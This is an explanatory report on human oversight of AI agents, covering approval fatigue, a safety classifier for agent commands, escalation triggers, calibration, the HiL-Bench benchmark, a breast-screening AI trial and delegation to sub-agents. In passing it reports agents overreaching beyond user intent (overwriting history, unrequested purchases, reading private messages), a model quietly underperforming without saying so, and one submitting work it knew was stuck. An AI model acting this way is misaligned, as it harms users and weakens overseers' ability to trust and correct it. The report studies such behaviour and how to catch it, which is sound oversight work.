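The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests pile up. But fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start. Automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's proposal instead of checking it, probably accounts for some of the rest. Testers may also have arrived with a habit of approving. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's own users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

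Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. Subtraction gives the other two numbers in the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 |

If either the testers or the classifier could veto a command, together they would stop 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. That raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have stopped about 16, so they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier.

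It matters a great deal whether the classifier or a person makes the final decision. Suppose the classifier only flagged dangerous commands and a person decided whether to run them. If people approved flagged commands as readily as the testers did, they would stop 137 and let 800 through, which is slightly worse than the testers did alone. A warning might make people more careful, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test that.

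The classifier described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reads the user's messages and the agent's requests, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't sway its decision. A quick first stage gives a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags a request, a second stage reasons through the case before deciding. In a test on 10,000 real requests from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless requests, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

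When the classifier blocks a request, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it stops instead.

The same tests included 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

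*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) provides some independent support for limiting what an automated reviewer reads. It tested language models that check other models' work. Showing them a detailed account of how the work was done lowered their miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised their false alarm rate from 39% to 60%. With equal numbers of good and flawed items, the detailed account was worth showing only if a missed error did at least about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm.

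### How far the Claude Code result reaches

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer protecting a real project. The 13.6% comes from people clicking through permission prompts in that situation, and a careful reviewer of a few important changes could do much better. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends personally reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that run a live service.

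Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded sessions for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. It found such harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The comparison used only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

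The two reported percentages alone can't show how often each mode leads to harm, because they cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto sessions, perhaps because auto sessions run longer. The percentages would then mean that about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto sessions per 100,000 were seriously harmful. The real flagging rates might favour auto mode instead.

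Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. Software developer Simon Willison agreed that it was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which limits what the agent can do instead of adding another reviewer.

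### Everyday actions and standing rules

Yan's experiment tested people outside the software industry on more familiar decisions. In August 2026, 113 participants in the United States supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

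One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. In a second group, a model let some actions through and asked the participants about the rest, and they blocked 53.9%. A third group began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. This group blocked only about 40%.

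The standing rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask". Most of the overreach therefore reached them as approval requests, and they approved 67% of those. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 at the time and "allow" rules permitted the other 15. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two of the seven overreach actions without blocking anything the tasks required, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

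In the second group, a model flagged actions and the participants decided whether to allow them. The model flagged all seven overreach actions, along with three that the tasks required, and the participants approved 46% of the overreach. Automatically refusing all ten would have stopped the overreach, but it would also have stopped the assistant from booking the airport ride that the user had requested.

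Part of Yan's sample wasn't randomised, because later recruits all went into the standing-rules group to bring up its numbers. Yan repeated the analysis with only the 94 participants from the earlier, randomised stage, 16 of whom wrote rules, and got a similar result. The rules group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action. In the full sample, the gap between the rules group and the model-filtered group was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

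Yan's first group caught more than four times the share of bad actions that Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that bad actions were more common in Yan's experiment. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so participants were often reminded that the assistant made bad proposals. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 other prompts. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where half of the requests were bad, participants caught 45% of the bad ones even with the simplest screen. None of these experiments varied the share of bad requests while keeping everything else the same, so the size of this effect is unknown.

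The people and the stakes also differed. Yan's participants were mainly there to supervise, and they read short descriptions in everyday language that included the amount or recipient. Before starting, they answered questions about whether an assistant should do things like read their messages uninvited. Anthropic's testers had a coding task to finish, and a dangerous shell command is harder to understand than an unwanted purchase. Neither group faced real consequences, but Yan's simulated assistant was spending "your" money and reading "your" messages.

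The two catch rates also measure slightly different things. Anthropic's testers had no good reason to approve a clearly dangerous command. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, even if the participant was happy with it. In the group asked to approve or block each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would find helpful. Excluding that action raises the group's blocking rate from about 60% to 68%. Some approvals may have been changes of mind rather than mistakes, although participants who wrote rules also approved 24 of 56 overreach actions of a kind they had earlier said they would never want.

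### Checking finished work

A checkpoint at the end gives the reviewer the finished work and often some test results. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well 36 people who could program in Python supervised a coding agent at that stage. Each completed six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, failed an automatic check in two, and contained a silent defect in the other two, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the check. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

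Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect, so asking reviewers how sure they were wouldn't have identified the bad approvals.

Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in only 35 did their tests or questions produce evidence that could have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Participants had revealing evidence but misread it in five tasks, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

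Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second. They saw the results of their first three tasks between the halves, though practice may also have helped. They extended their checks about as often in the second half, but targeted them better and interpreted the results more accurately.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. The tasks were short, and the researchers planted the defects. The share resolved ranged from 8% for one defect to 75% for another, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects they chose.

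### How many checkpoints, and where

These results support using a small number of enforced checkpoints. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% late in one. If reviewers given a shorter list of questions kept catching 17%, they would stop as many dangerous commands as reviewers catching 5% on a longer list, even if the shorter list included only about 30% of the dangerous commands on the longer one. But 17% is still poor, so better screens and some automatic blocking are also needed.

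Long tasks benefit from a review of the plan or the first few steps, because early errors cause the most rework. The reviewer needs to see the agent's assumptions and have enough time to question them. The agent still needs to pause just before any action that is hard to undo, since it may have departed from the plan by then. The reviewer then needs to see what the action will do, given everything that came before it.

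At the end of a task, the reviewer should test a requirement that the automatic checks don't cover. In Dissanayake and colleagues' refund task, entering one refund would have exposed the defect with less effort than reading all the code.

When a classifier can recognise an action that should never happen, the software should block it outright, because a person who can override the block with one click may do so most of the time. People are more useful when they have information that the classifier lacks. For example, Claude Code's classifier often failed to judge whether the user had really agreed to an action, which the user is best placed to answer. The software should ask about the specific consequence, such as overwriting a colleague's work, because users would tend to approve a general request to continue out of habit.

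The catch rates in these studies won't transfer to other workplaces, but an organisation can measure its own by copying Anthropic's method and occasionally showing reviewers a bad request that can't run. If reviewers stop 2 out of 20 of these, the checkpoint is catching roughly 10% of bad requests. The designer should use that figure in the cost calculation instead of assuming that anyone who clicked "approve" had checked the request.

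## Setting the rule for when an agent stops and asks

A checkpoint only needs a position in the workflow, but an escalation rule also needs a trigger that the software can detect before a mistake happens and that separates doubtful cases from ordinary ones. No trigger does this perfectly, so a designer has to know which mistakes each one misses.

Consider a hypothetical agent that pays a company's supplier invoices. Its designer could choose any of these triggers:

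| Trigger | When the agent asks | A mistake that gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own confidence | It is unsure which supplier sent an invoice | A forged invoice that the agent confidently accepts |
| Missing or contradictory instructions | The invoice and the purchase order show different amounts | A gap that the agent fills with a guess |
| A separate risk score | A fraud model gives the invoice a high score | A new kind of fraud, unlike anything in the fraud model's training data |
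| A fixed list of actions | The payment is above $5,000 | Ten wrong payments of $900 each |

The fixed list is the easiest to enforce and audit. It works much like a checkpoint, except that the agent pauses wherever a listed action comes up in the task. But it applies regardless of how doubtful a case is. The agent would have to ask about the office rent every month, even if the payment has never been wrong.

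A list also covers only the cases its author thought of. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that nobody can write a complete one. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's email and may decline unsolicited media requests. That permission is usually sensible, but not when the journalist is also a long-standing collaborator. They recommend writing down what rules one can, inspecting what the agent does, and revising the rules.

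The same agent also declines meetings. It has a good reason each time, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. None of the triggers in the table would fire, since each decision is confident, clear, low-risk and permitted. Baum and colleagues therefore add a trigger for drift, which is based on the pattern across many actions. A weekly count of declined meetings by type of person would be enough here. Their paper is philosophical and doesn't test any of these triggers.

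Any rule that relies on an agent to report its own doubts also depends on the agent's honesty. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without saying so.

### When the agent is confident and wrong

A confidence trigger, which stops the agent when its confidence falls below a threshold, misses any error that scores above the threshold. Raising the threshold catches more errors but also interrupts more correct actions. If an agent is 95% confident that a forged invoice is genuine, a threshold of 96% would stop the payment, but it would also stop payment of every genuine invoice that scored 95%.

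Shaikh simulated how confident errors affect a system in which a weaker model hands questions to a stronger one when its confidence falls too low. The weaker model could answer 60% of questions correctly, and Shaikh made some of its wrong answers produce the same signals as right ones. When 30% of its errors were hidden this way, the system's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of questions handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, so a falling escalation rate doesn't by itself show that a model needs less help. The simulation can't show how often real agents are confidently wrong.

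Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful either. Suppose agents A and B each get 80 of 100 cases right. Agent A reports 80% confidence every time. Agent B reports 95% on 80 cases, of which 76 are right, and 20% on the other 20, of which 4 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. If a wrong action costs as much as four reviews, an agent should ask when its confidence is below 75%. Agent A therefore never asks, and its 20 errors cost as much as 80 reviews. Agent B asks about 20 cases and makes 4 errors on the rest, which together cost as much as 36 reviews if the reviewer is always right.

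Shaikh recommends the Brier score because it reflects this difference. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Agent A scores 0.16 and agent B scores 0.07.

An organisation can check calibration by finding the right answers for a sample of past cases, including ones the agent handled without asking. Suppose the agent reported about 95% confidence on 200 of these cases and got 176 right. That is 88%, so the software should treat a reported 95% as 88%. If a wrong action costs as much as ten reviews, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 90% likely to be right, so these cases should go to a person even though they looked safe at 95%. The correction holds only while new cases resemble the sample.

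### Eight models, eight habits of asking

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested when language models choose to ask. They had eight models from four families predict real, recorded decisions: whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A prediction counted as right if it matched what people had actually done, even if a lender had made a poor decision.

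Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the decision to a person. In most runs, the prompt included a hint about accuracy, such as that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared cases with different hints to see how often each model handed over the decision at each level of accuracy. They defined a model's implicit threshold as the level at which it handed over the decision half the time.

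The thresholds varied widely. GPT-5-mini's was 53% and Qwen3.5-9B's was 56%, so both acted on predictions only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. GPT-5-nano's was 91% and Llama 4 Maverick's was 92%. On the fitted line, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B would still have asked more than half the time at 100% accuracy. Model size didn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model had a higher threshold (81%) than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini had a much lower threshold than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

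The prompts in these runs didn't mention costs, so no threshold was right or wrong. But because the models' defaults differ so much, swapping one model for another can change a company's escalation policy even if nobody edits the instructions. At the same 75% threshold, GPT-5-mini would act too often and GPT-5-nano would ask too often.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hints to estimate how accurate the models believed they were. If a model asked as often without a hint as it had with a hint that put accuracy at 90%, they inferred that it believed it was about 90% accurate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 (66%) combinations of model and case type. The method is indirect, since it assumes that a model treats its own beliefs about its accuracy the same way it treats a stated accuracy.

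Averages hid some of the largest errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on one type of loan case and overestimated it by 27 points on one type of Wikipedia comment. An organisation should therefore check calibration separately for each kind of case. Overconfidence also does not always make a model act too readily. Mixtral 8x7B asked more readily than most models, even though it estimated its accuracy at 97% and no model's actual accuracy averaged more than 80%.

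DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking, let them reason for longer, or did both. The models got better at deciding when to ask, but mainly when given both. A decision counted as correct if the model asked when its accuracy on that type of case was below 75% and acted when it was above.

| What the model had, besides the accuracy hint | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
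|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| The costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| The costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Giving Qwen3.5-9B the costs barely improved its escalation decisions unless it could also reason about those costs. Reasoning without the costs made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less often, so its escalation decisions were no better.

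Training worked better than prompting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost of an error, and comparing the result with the cost of asking. After training, the model made the correct decision almost 100% of the time, including on film preferences, which the training examples had left out.

That success depended on the hint. Without it, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and used it in the same arithmetic. It still made the right decision about 84% of the time, but that figure overstates its ability, because a bad guess doesn't always change the decision. If an error costs as much as 50 reviews, the threshold is 98%, so any guess between 75% and 85% leads the model to ask, which is nearly always right. When an error cost as much as four reviews, the guess did affect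 the decision, and only 48% to 68% of decisions were correct.

The model had learned to apply the cost rule but not to estimate its own chance of being right. Newer models may behave differently, but a designer still needs a source for the accuracy figure. It could be the track record of a tool the agent uses, or a classifier score like the one that triggers escalation in Safin and Balta's document system.

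### Noticing that information is missing

An agent can be good at a job and still fail because nobody told it something it needed to know. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice when this happens. The benchmark, released in April 2026, has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Annotators started with tasks that leading models could already do, then hid, made vague or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of racing data without defining "quick". Another asks about schools in northern California but names schools in southern California.

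The agent can't find the missing information in its files, but it has a tool for asking a person, who is played by another language model. That model answers if the question asks for any of the missing information, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure they call Ask-F1. It combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking:

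Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table compares three ways an agent could ask about five gaps in a task. The row with 50 questions is an example from Trinh and colleagues.

| Questions asked | Questions that target a gap | Gaps resolved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 100% | 20% | 33% |
| 4 | 3 | 3 of 5 | 75% | 60% | 67% |
| 50 | 4 | 4 of 5 | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |

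Ask-F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything or by asking one safe question. It also gives the two equal weight, which won't suit every workplace. If an irrelevant question wastes a minute and a missed gap wastes a day, an organisation should prefer more questions than Ask-F1 rewards.

Trinh and colleagues ran four models with all the information supplied, then with some of it missing and the tool available. A model passed a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeded.

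| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, able to ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

Part of this collapse occurs because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. On the database tasks, which average four gaps each, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps independently would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. That is close to the 39% of database tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 passed. If better asking raised the chance for each gap to 80%, the same calculation would give 79% instead of 36%.

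The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked too few questions and resolved only 14% of the gaps in database tasks, although 55% of its questions addressed a real gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved 59% of those gaps, but its questions were broader and only 36% of them addressed a real gap. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. This happened in 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues' automated judge classed as alignment failures. For a model with that habit, a separate detector that reads its reasoning and forces a pause might help more than training it to notice gaps, though Trinh and colleagues didn't test one.

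The timing of an agent's questions also matters. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and the tool for asking, but no access to the databases, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. The agent could notice most gaps only after looking at the data and finding, for instance, several columns that could each be the "overall" rating. The drop was smallest for contradictions, since both conflicting statements often appeared in the request. A product that collects all the agent's questions before work begins will therefore miss most gaps of this kind.

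Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for a question that addressed a gap, lost 0.1 for one that was irrelevant or repeated, and earned a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. If only the points for individual questions are counted, asking raises the model's expected score whenever the chance of addressing a gap is above 25%, and a designer could raise that threshold by increasing the penalty. After training, the model asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something that isn't specific to one kind of task.

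Current models do much better than the four in the original test. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3.

The leaderboard doesn't label its main number, but it is almost certainly the percentage of tasks passed in at least one of three attempts, rather than Ask-F1. GPT-5.4 has 9.7 on the leaderboard. In Trinh and colleagues' results, it passed about 9% of tasks across the two domains, while its Ask-F1 averaged about 34%. Claude Opus 4.6 passed only about 24% of tasks in those results, so some conditions may have changed since the original test. Comparisons within the leaderboard are therefore safer than comparisons with the original results.

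A score near 80 means that the best agents now find most of what they need to ask, but it doesn't measure how many questions they ask. An agent that asks forty questions per task could have the same pass rate as one that asks four, but it would exhaust its user.

HiL-Bench also can't measure how often an agent interrupts someone when its instructions are complete, because every task in it has gaps. Its simulated person knows every answer, while a real manager may be busy, mistaken or unsure what "quick" means.

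### A risk score that directs radiologists

The strongest evidence for directing human attention with a risk score comes from breast screening. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results.

In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The score therefore determined whether a second person read the examination, and every examination had at least one human reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance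 and characteristics of breast cancer* that 7.2% of examinations scored 10. Another 0.7% received no score, mostly because the software failed, and these had the standard double reading.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
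| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The AI group had higher sensitivity with 44% fewer readings and no meaningful increase in false alarms.

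The result for interval cancers is less certain. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did, but it doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The higher sensitivity also depends on the extra cancers found at screening, some of which might never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that the trial's analyses didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

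Routing alone may not explain the improvement. For examinations that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists could see after first reading the images without the marks. Radiologists also knew the risk score, and Hernström and colleagues wanted it to make them look harder at high-risk examinations and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. People approving agents' actions seem more likely to miss a bad request when such requests are rare, so a separate queue for risky requests could help by telling reviewers when to expect them. But the trial didn't test the effect of the queue by itself, and a low score could make a reviewer careless. Sánchez describes smaller studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer or made a wrong suggestion.

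Under the trial's rules, the radiologists were to recall women in the highest-risk 1% for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of that group. Hernström and colleagues credit such decisions with keeping false alarms down, at 772 in the AI group and 765 in the other. A designer who had made the software recall everyone above the cut-off would have removed this protection.

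A risk score can also miss the cases that people miss. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a study of past examinations, scored 1,254 cancers on a similar 10-point scale. Of the cancers that radiologists had caught, 92.7% scored 10, compared with 40.0% of interval cancers. Of the 305 interval cancers, 23 had the lowest score. Lång and colleagues cite similar figures for the software in the Swedish trial. Some interval cancers probably weren't visible at screening, so neither a person nor software could have caught them. Even so, a test that uses only errors people have already caught will make a risk score look better than it is.

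This trial tested sorting images with an external score, so it isn't evidence that an agent can judge itself. Lång and colleagues report that the software's developers used more than 200,000 examinations, with cancers confirmed by biopsy. Each new mammogram was also the same kind of case as the earlier ones. An office agent, by contrast, might answer a complaint, change a database and book a flight in the same hour, and its organisation may have no record of which past actions were wrong. The trial is most relevant to narrow, repetitive work with known outcomes, such as checking invoices against confirmed fraud.

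### Combining triggers

For the most damaging actions, a fixed list of actions that always require asking is usually better than a confidence threshold. If a wrong payment costs as much as 50 reviews and the reviewer is reliable, the agent should ask unless it has at least a 98% chance of being right. Showing that an agent is that accurate takes a lot of checking. If an agent was right only 98% of the time, a reviewer who checked 150 randomly chosen payments would still find no errors about 5% of the time. Until the organisation has that much evidence, making the agent ask every time is simpler.

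For less damaging actions, a risk score or a calibrated confidence score can be used to select which cases go to a person, and the agent should be able to ask about missing information at any point in the task. Asking it to list the values it filled in would help expose guesses. If it writes that it took "quick" to mean under 25 seconds, a person can correct the number without having to find the guess first. When a scoring tool fails, the software can fall back on the usual human review, as the Swedish trial did with unscored examinations.

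Adding triggers makes the agent ask more often. If three triggers each flag 10% of cases independently, the agent will ask about 27% of cases. A designer should judge a new trigger by the cases that only it flags. Suppose the agent would have been right in 95% of those cases, and a mistake costs as much as ten reviews. The expected loss from not asking is then half the cost of a review, so the organisation would do better without the trigger.

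## Replacing a person's sub-task with a specialised agent

An escalation rule still sends some cases to a person, whereas delegation removes the person from a sub-task altogether. The person also used to catch mistakes from earlier steps while doing the sub-task, so comparing the sub-agent's mistakes on the sub-task with the person's doesn't fully test whether the replacement is safe.

Suppose an agent enters orders from customers' emails, and a human handler then books the deliveries. The agent gets 4% of orders wrong. The handler notices half of these, perhaps because a café that usually buys 4 chairs seems to have ordered 400, but books 2% of deliveries wrongly. In every 1,000 deliveries, about 20 go wrong because of the order and 20 because of the booking, or 4% in total.

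A sub-agent then replaces the handler. Like the handler, it books 2% of deliveries wrongly, but it detects only a tenth of the wrong orders. That leaves 36 wrong orders and adds 20 wrong bookings, so about 56 deliveries in 1,000 (5.6%) go wrong. (A few deliveries have both errors, so the exact rates are 4.0% with the handler and 5.5% with the sub-agent.) Errors rise by about 40%, even though the sub-agent books deliveries as accurately as the handler did.

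The total would return to 40 if the sub-agent made only 4 booking mistakes per 1,000 instead of 20, or if a separate check caught 16 of the 36 remaining wrong orders. The check may be easier to build, since ordinary software can flag an order that is far larger than usual.

### What a person notices at each step

A company might want an agent to recommend one of three suppliers, a job that a purchasing clerk used to do. The orchestrator might split the task by asking a different sub-agent to study each supplier. A clerk who read all three sets of accounts might notice that two of the suppliers have the same owner, which matters if the company wants one as a backup for the other. If each sub-agent reads only one set, none of them can notice this.

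*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework for handing work to agents, recommends that an orchestrator delegate a sub-task only if someone can check the result precisely, and otherwise keep splitting it until the parts are small enough to check. Splitting makes each part easier to verify, but it doesn't help with facts that appear only when someone looks at several parts together, and more splitting creates more places to miss them.

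The orchestrator then chooses a sub-agent for each part. Tomašev and colleagues want it to look for evidence of the right skills, such as a record of past work or a certificate from a trusted body. They also warn that an agent may be reluctant to challenge or reject a request. A clerk who received accounts in an unfamiliar format would probably say so, but a poorly matched agent could give a confident answer instead.

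Next, the orchestrator passes on instructions and background. The clerk may remember that one supplier delivered late all last winter, but a sub-agent has only the information it receives or can look up. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an unavoidable drawback of using several agents. A single agent keeps one history of everything it has done, while a team has to compress that history into messages.

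The sub-agent also needs permission to use tools. Tomašev and colleagues recommend passing on only the access that the sub-task requires, so a sub-agent might be able to read the accounts but not email the supplier. This limits the harm a faulty or hijacked sub-agent can do, but it also limits what the sub-agent can notice. Without access to the delivery records, it cannot find the late deliveries. Unless the data is sensitive, it therefore makes sense to grant read access more generously than permission to change things.

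A sub-agent usually returns a short summary when it finishes. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a sub-agent spent only a few steps analysing data on teaching assistants' workloads and returned a summary that left out important details. The sub-agents that prepared the spreadsheet and the email relied on that summary, and the task failed after 41 steps, whereas a single agent completed it correctly in 21. A person preparing the email might have noticed that the summary lacked detail and opened the original data.

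The orchestrator has to decide whether to accept the sub-agent's result. It can run tests on code, but a summary is harder to judge without the source material. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest using outside auditors and cryptographic proofs. These proofs can show, without revealing private data, that a sub-agent carried out an agreed calculation, but not that it was the right calculation to do.

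Finally, the orchestrator combines the results, which may conflict in ways it can't detect. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two sub-agents that assume different financial years, one ending in December and the other in March. If each reports a supplier's annual revenue, both figures may be correct, but comparing them will be misleading. A clerk who looked up both figures would probably have noticed the dates. A designer could require each sub-agent to return its assumptions with its answer, so that the orchestrator would at least receive both dates.

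### Why the orchestrator has to check

Errors add up over sub-tasks as they do over steps. Suppose a task has four sub-tasks, each with an independent 5% chance of an error that spoils the result. The task then fails 1 − 0.95^4 = 18.5% of the time. If the orchestrator catches and corrects three quarters of the errors, the chance of an uncorrected error in each sub-task falls to 1.25%, and the task fails 1 − 0.9875^4 = 4.9% of the time.

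In this example, an orchestrator that catches three quarters of the errors only brings the whole task's error rate down to about that of a single sub-task. With ten sub-tasks, it would have to catch about 90% to do the same. An orchestrator that splits work more finely therefore has to catch a larger share of the errors, unless the smaller sub-tasks are also less likely to go wrong.

It is tempting to say that splitting the task raised the error rate from 5% to 18.5%. But one agent that did all four sub-tasks with the same accuracy, and without any checks, would also fail 18.5% of the time. Error amplification is the error rate of the multi-agent system divided by that of a single agent on the same task, so the result depends heavily on whether anyone checks either of them:

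| Multi-agent system | Single-agent baseline | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked, fails 18.5% | Unchecked, fails 18.5% | 1.0 |
| Unchecked, fails 18.5% | A person catches three quarters of errors, fails 4.9% | 3.8 |
| Orchestrator catches three quarters of errors, fails 4.9% | Unchecked, fails 18.5% | 0.26 |

The second row is the most relevant to an organisation that replaces a person. Failures nearly quadruple because the person's checks are lost. Removing the person while keeping a single agent would have caused the same increase.

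The calculation also assumes that the orchestrator makes no mistakes. If it splits or combines the work wrongly 3% of the time, the failure rate rises from 4.9% to 7.8%, and even perfect sub-agents couldn't bring it below 3%. An orchestrator that misunderstands the task may also approve results that share its misunderstanding. For example, if it mistakenly tells all four sub-agents to use last year's prices, it won't notice the error in their results.

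Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, examined failed tasks in four kinds of multi-agent system, covering research, coding, web browsing and document retrieval. They found that the orchestrator caused a substantial majority of the failures, while sub-agents caused 32.4%.

Zhu and colleagues also scored how well different models, acting as orchestrators, detected and recovered from sub-agents' errors. Scores ranged from 25 out of 100 for DeepSeek-R1 to 97 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Good error handling didn't guarantee task success, however. Kimi-K2 scored 95 but completed only 10% of the tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the most, at 44%. These are 2025 models, so the results are a poor guide to what current orchestrators can do, but the gap between error handling and task success is a reason to test both.

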